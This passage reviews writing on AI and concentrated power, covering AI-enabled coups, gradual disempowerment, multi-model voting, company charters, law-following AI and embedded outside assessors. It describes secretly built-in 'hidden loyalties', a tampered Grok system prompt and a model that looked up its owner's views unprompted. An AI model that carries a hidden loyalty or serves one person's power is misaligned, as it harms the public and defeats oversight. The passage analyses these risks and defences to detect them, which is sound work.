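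The scenario depends on how fast AI improves. If the leading project is six months ahead and AI capability doubles every year, its system is about 1.4 times as capable as the next one. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its system 64 times as capable, and the others may be unable to catch up. Forethought does not claim to know which rate is more realistic, and it lists other outcomes in which bottlenecks slow progress or competitors soon close the gap.

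A company is less likely than a state to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Forethought expects such a takeover to be rushed if nobody has prepared for it. Forethought would therefore prefer a coalition of democracies to run the AI project from the start, under temporary rules that members must renegotiate after some years. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it.

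Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that nobody could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Suppose country A has 300 million people and three votes, and country B has 100 million people and one vote. If B's population grows to 3 billion, B still has one vote, so each citizen of A has 30 times as much voting power as each citizen of B. Forethought acknowledges this drawback, which is one reason to make the rules temporary.

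Forethought's case for leaving most countries out is weaker. It argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including everyone else adds only one or two more, but those last one or two cover most of humanity. It also cites a survey in which support for rule by a strong leader or the military was 31 percent in likely member countries and 64 percent across all 24 countries surveyed. This is a reason to worry about how a global vote would turn out, but it doesn't give the coalition a right to rule the people it excludes. Forethought would offer them a large share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but these promises would be hard to enforce against a coalition with a superintelligence.

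### Seized power and lost influence

A small group might also use AI to take over an existing state. Anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, because soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to sign orders (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025). If AI does the work of both, a leader needs far fewer people to cooperate.

They describe three dangers. A head of state or a company could openly make AI systems loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into a system that others then trust. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They recommend that AI developers forbid systems that serve one person's power, check models for hidden loyalties, and make sure that several groups have access to advanced capabilities.

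Grok offers modest evidence for the second danger. One employee got a political instruction past xAI's review, and a later model began looking up its owner's opinions without being told to. But users noticed both problems within days, and someone planning to seize a country would hide his work better. He would also have to get his systems into the army or the police first. Most states still rely on human soldiers, and rival agencies could use their own AI to look for plots. These are good reasons to think a coup of this kind is not imminent. They also suggest acting early, since it is much easier to forbid personal loyalty in military AI before an army depends on it.

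*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. States have looked after their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can replace people in these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. People would keep the right to vote, but the other pressures that make governments listen would weaken. Losing influence over the economy, culture or the state could also reduce people's influence over the other two.

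If AI took over most jobs, a general strike would cost the state less tax revenue. Suppose a state raises 120 units of tax a year, and 96 of them depend on people's work. A one-month strike costs it 8 units. If only 12 units depend on people's work, the same strike costs it 1. If most of the rest comes from a few AI companies, a threat by one of them to move abroad could worry ministers more than a strike by the whole country. Government would then answer more to money, even if no official took a bribe.

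Pensioners are a good counterexample. Most of them no longer work or fight, but few governments dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Norway also stayed a democracy after it found oil, even though the state could live on the revenue. By contrast, many countries that found oil before they had strong democratic institutions did not become democratic. This suggests that established institutions can protect people whose work the state doesn't need. But pensioners live among voters who work and expect to retire one day. Norway's case is encouraging but not a full test, because no country has yet had to keep its elections meaningful when almost nobody's labour matters.

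### A state too strong or too weak

All of these scenarios put too much power in too few hands. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also consider the opposite danger. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society keep each other in balance. AI could upset that balance by making the state either too strong or too weak relative to society.

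A "despotic Leviathan" is a state that can watch and control everyone. Officials currently make many decisions using their own judgement, and they can show mercy or leak to a newspaper. If AI takes over these decisions, ministers can change how the whole state behaves at once. The opposite extreme is an "absent Leviathan", a state that can no longer govern because companies, gangs and private citizens have equally powerful AI and stop taking the state seriously.

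Better AI does not automatically make a state stronger. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department that tested a fraud-detection system. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the model identified as fake didn't exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. A despot would run into such problems too, though he might solve them by automating the follow-up as well.

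The two dangers sometimes call for opposite policies. Restricting the best AI to governments would help against armed gangs but make a despotic state more likely, while releasing it to everyone would make a despotic state less likely but strengthen the gangs. Bullock and colleagues recommend human oversight, privacy-protecting technology and new ways for citizens to take part. These mainly protect people from an overpowering state, and a weak state would struggle to enforce them on anyone else. The corridor is therefore more useful as a warning against fixing one danger by creating the other than as a guide to a particular decision.

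### Several models, or public ownership

A government could reduce its dependence on one supplier by using several. As with the Parliament of Angels, a majority of five AIs is wrong less than 1 percent of the time if each has an independent 10 percent chance of error. If the owner of one AI makes it always vote the wrong way, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the other four make a mistake, which happens about 5 percent of the time. That is a noticeable loss of accuracy, but if the government used only that AI, its owner would control every decision.

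Comparing models also makes tampering easier to detect. Grok stood out from ChatGPT and Gemini only with its July prompt. But the comparison would miss a slant that all the suppliers share, such as a preference for light regulation of AI companies. It would also fail if one person wrote the instructions for all five models. For example, an Albanian official who sets the weights for price and quality can choose the winner of a tender no matter how many untampered models add up the scores.

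Public ownership would remove the supplier's profit motive. A state could train its own model or take over a private one, and run it on its own computers. Forethought prefers governments to companies because democracies' checks on political power have at least been tested, and shareholders represent only a small part of society. However, the agency that built Diella is public, and prosecutors accuse its former leaders of rigging tenders. Public ownership would also give control of the model to whichever party had just won an election. A better arrangement might resemble a central bank, with a governor ministers cannot easily dismiss and goals that parliament sets in public.

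### Charters, and AI that obeys the law

AI companies have published documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The political economist Andrew Hall thinks these documents contain serious ideas but do not bind anyone. In Free Systems, he compares the companies to enlightened absolute monarchs. Each company writes, interprets and enforces its own document and can rewrite it the next day, and no outside body can stop it.

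The AI delegates that Hall hopes will one day act for citizens in politics would have the same weakness. A company owns the model each delegate runs on and can change the delegate's behaviour at any time. Hall asks what would happen if you told your delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it. He wants companies to have something like a lawyer's duty to put the client first, with technology that makes violations detectable.

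A company has little reason to restrict itself while its rivals remain free. Hall suggests that it could promise to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work, on the condition that its competitors make equivalent promises. No company would then have to go first and lose business. This could work among a few large companies if somebody trustworthy decided what counts as equivalent. But a single company could refuse and leave all the others unbound, so legislators would probably have to require the commitment. Hall would like companies, researchers, governments and citizens' groups to negotiate binding rules at a constitutional convention. He concedes that government threats, competition and public pressure are each too weak now to make companies share power, but hopes that they can reinforce one another.

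The law already binds officials, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users demand them. This would restore one of the checks lost when automation replaces people who could refuse unlawful orders. In the Robodebt affair, such an AI might have refused to raise debts by averaging income after the first legal warning.

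Officials obtained favourable legal advice for Robodebt in 2017, so an AI would have had to decide which lawyers to believe. It would have continued the scheme if it deferred to the government's own lawyers, and acted as an unappointed judge if it relied on its own reading of the law. The most workable rule is probably for it to stop and ask a court when the law is seriously in doubt and the harm would be large. But that rule would not restrain rulers who can change the law themselves. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, an AI that followed every statute would still serve seven hereditary rulers.

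### Outside assessors

An independent party would also have to check that a model follows its charter or the law. In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI companies began to let outsiders do some of this work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

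OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements improve on tests from outside, which can examine a model's answers but not the training data or internal messages that explain them. An assessor with employee-like access might have found out in a day who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. Such access may be the only realistic way to find a hidden loyalty built in during training.

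Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but less power. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their agency can fine it or restrict its business. Anthropic invited METR, which can't order a change to a model. In Bovens's terms, the METR staff can get information and ask questions, but only somebody else can impose consequences.

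The limits on publication matter most when a report is politically awkward. Suppose assessors found in September that a model used by government offices favoured one party. If they agreed to a two-month delay, voters would not hear about it until after a November election. Redactions are sometimes justified, because a report could reveal a security weakness or a customer's secrets. But the prompt a government wrote for its AI might count as a customer's secret too, and citizens would need to see it to know what the AI had been told to do.

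An assessor at the AI company may never see that prompt, since a ministry could add it on its own computers after buying the model. A state that governed with AI would therefore need assessors in the ministry as well as at the company. Parliament could give them a legal right of entry, set a short deadline for publication, and let a court, rather than the company or the minister, decide what to redact.
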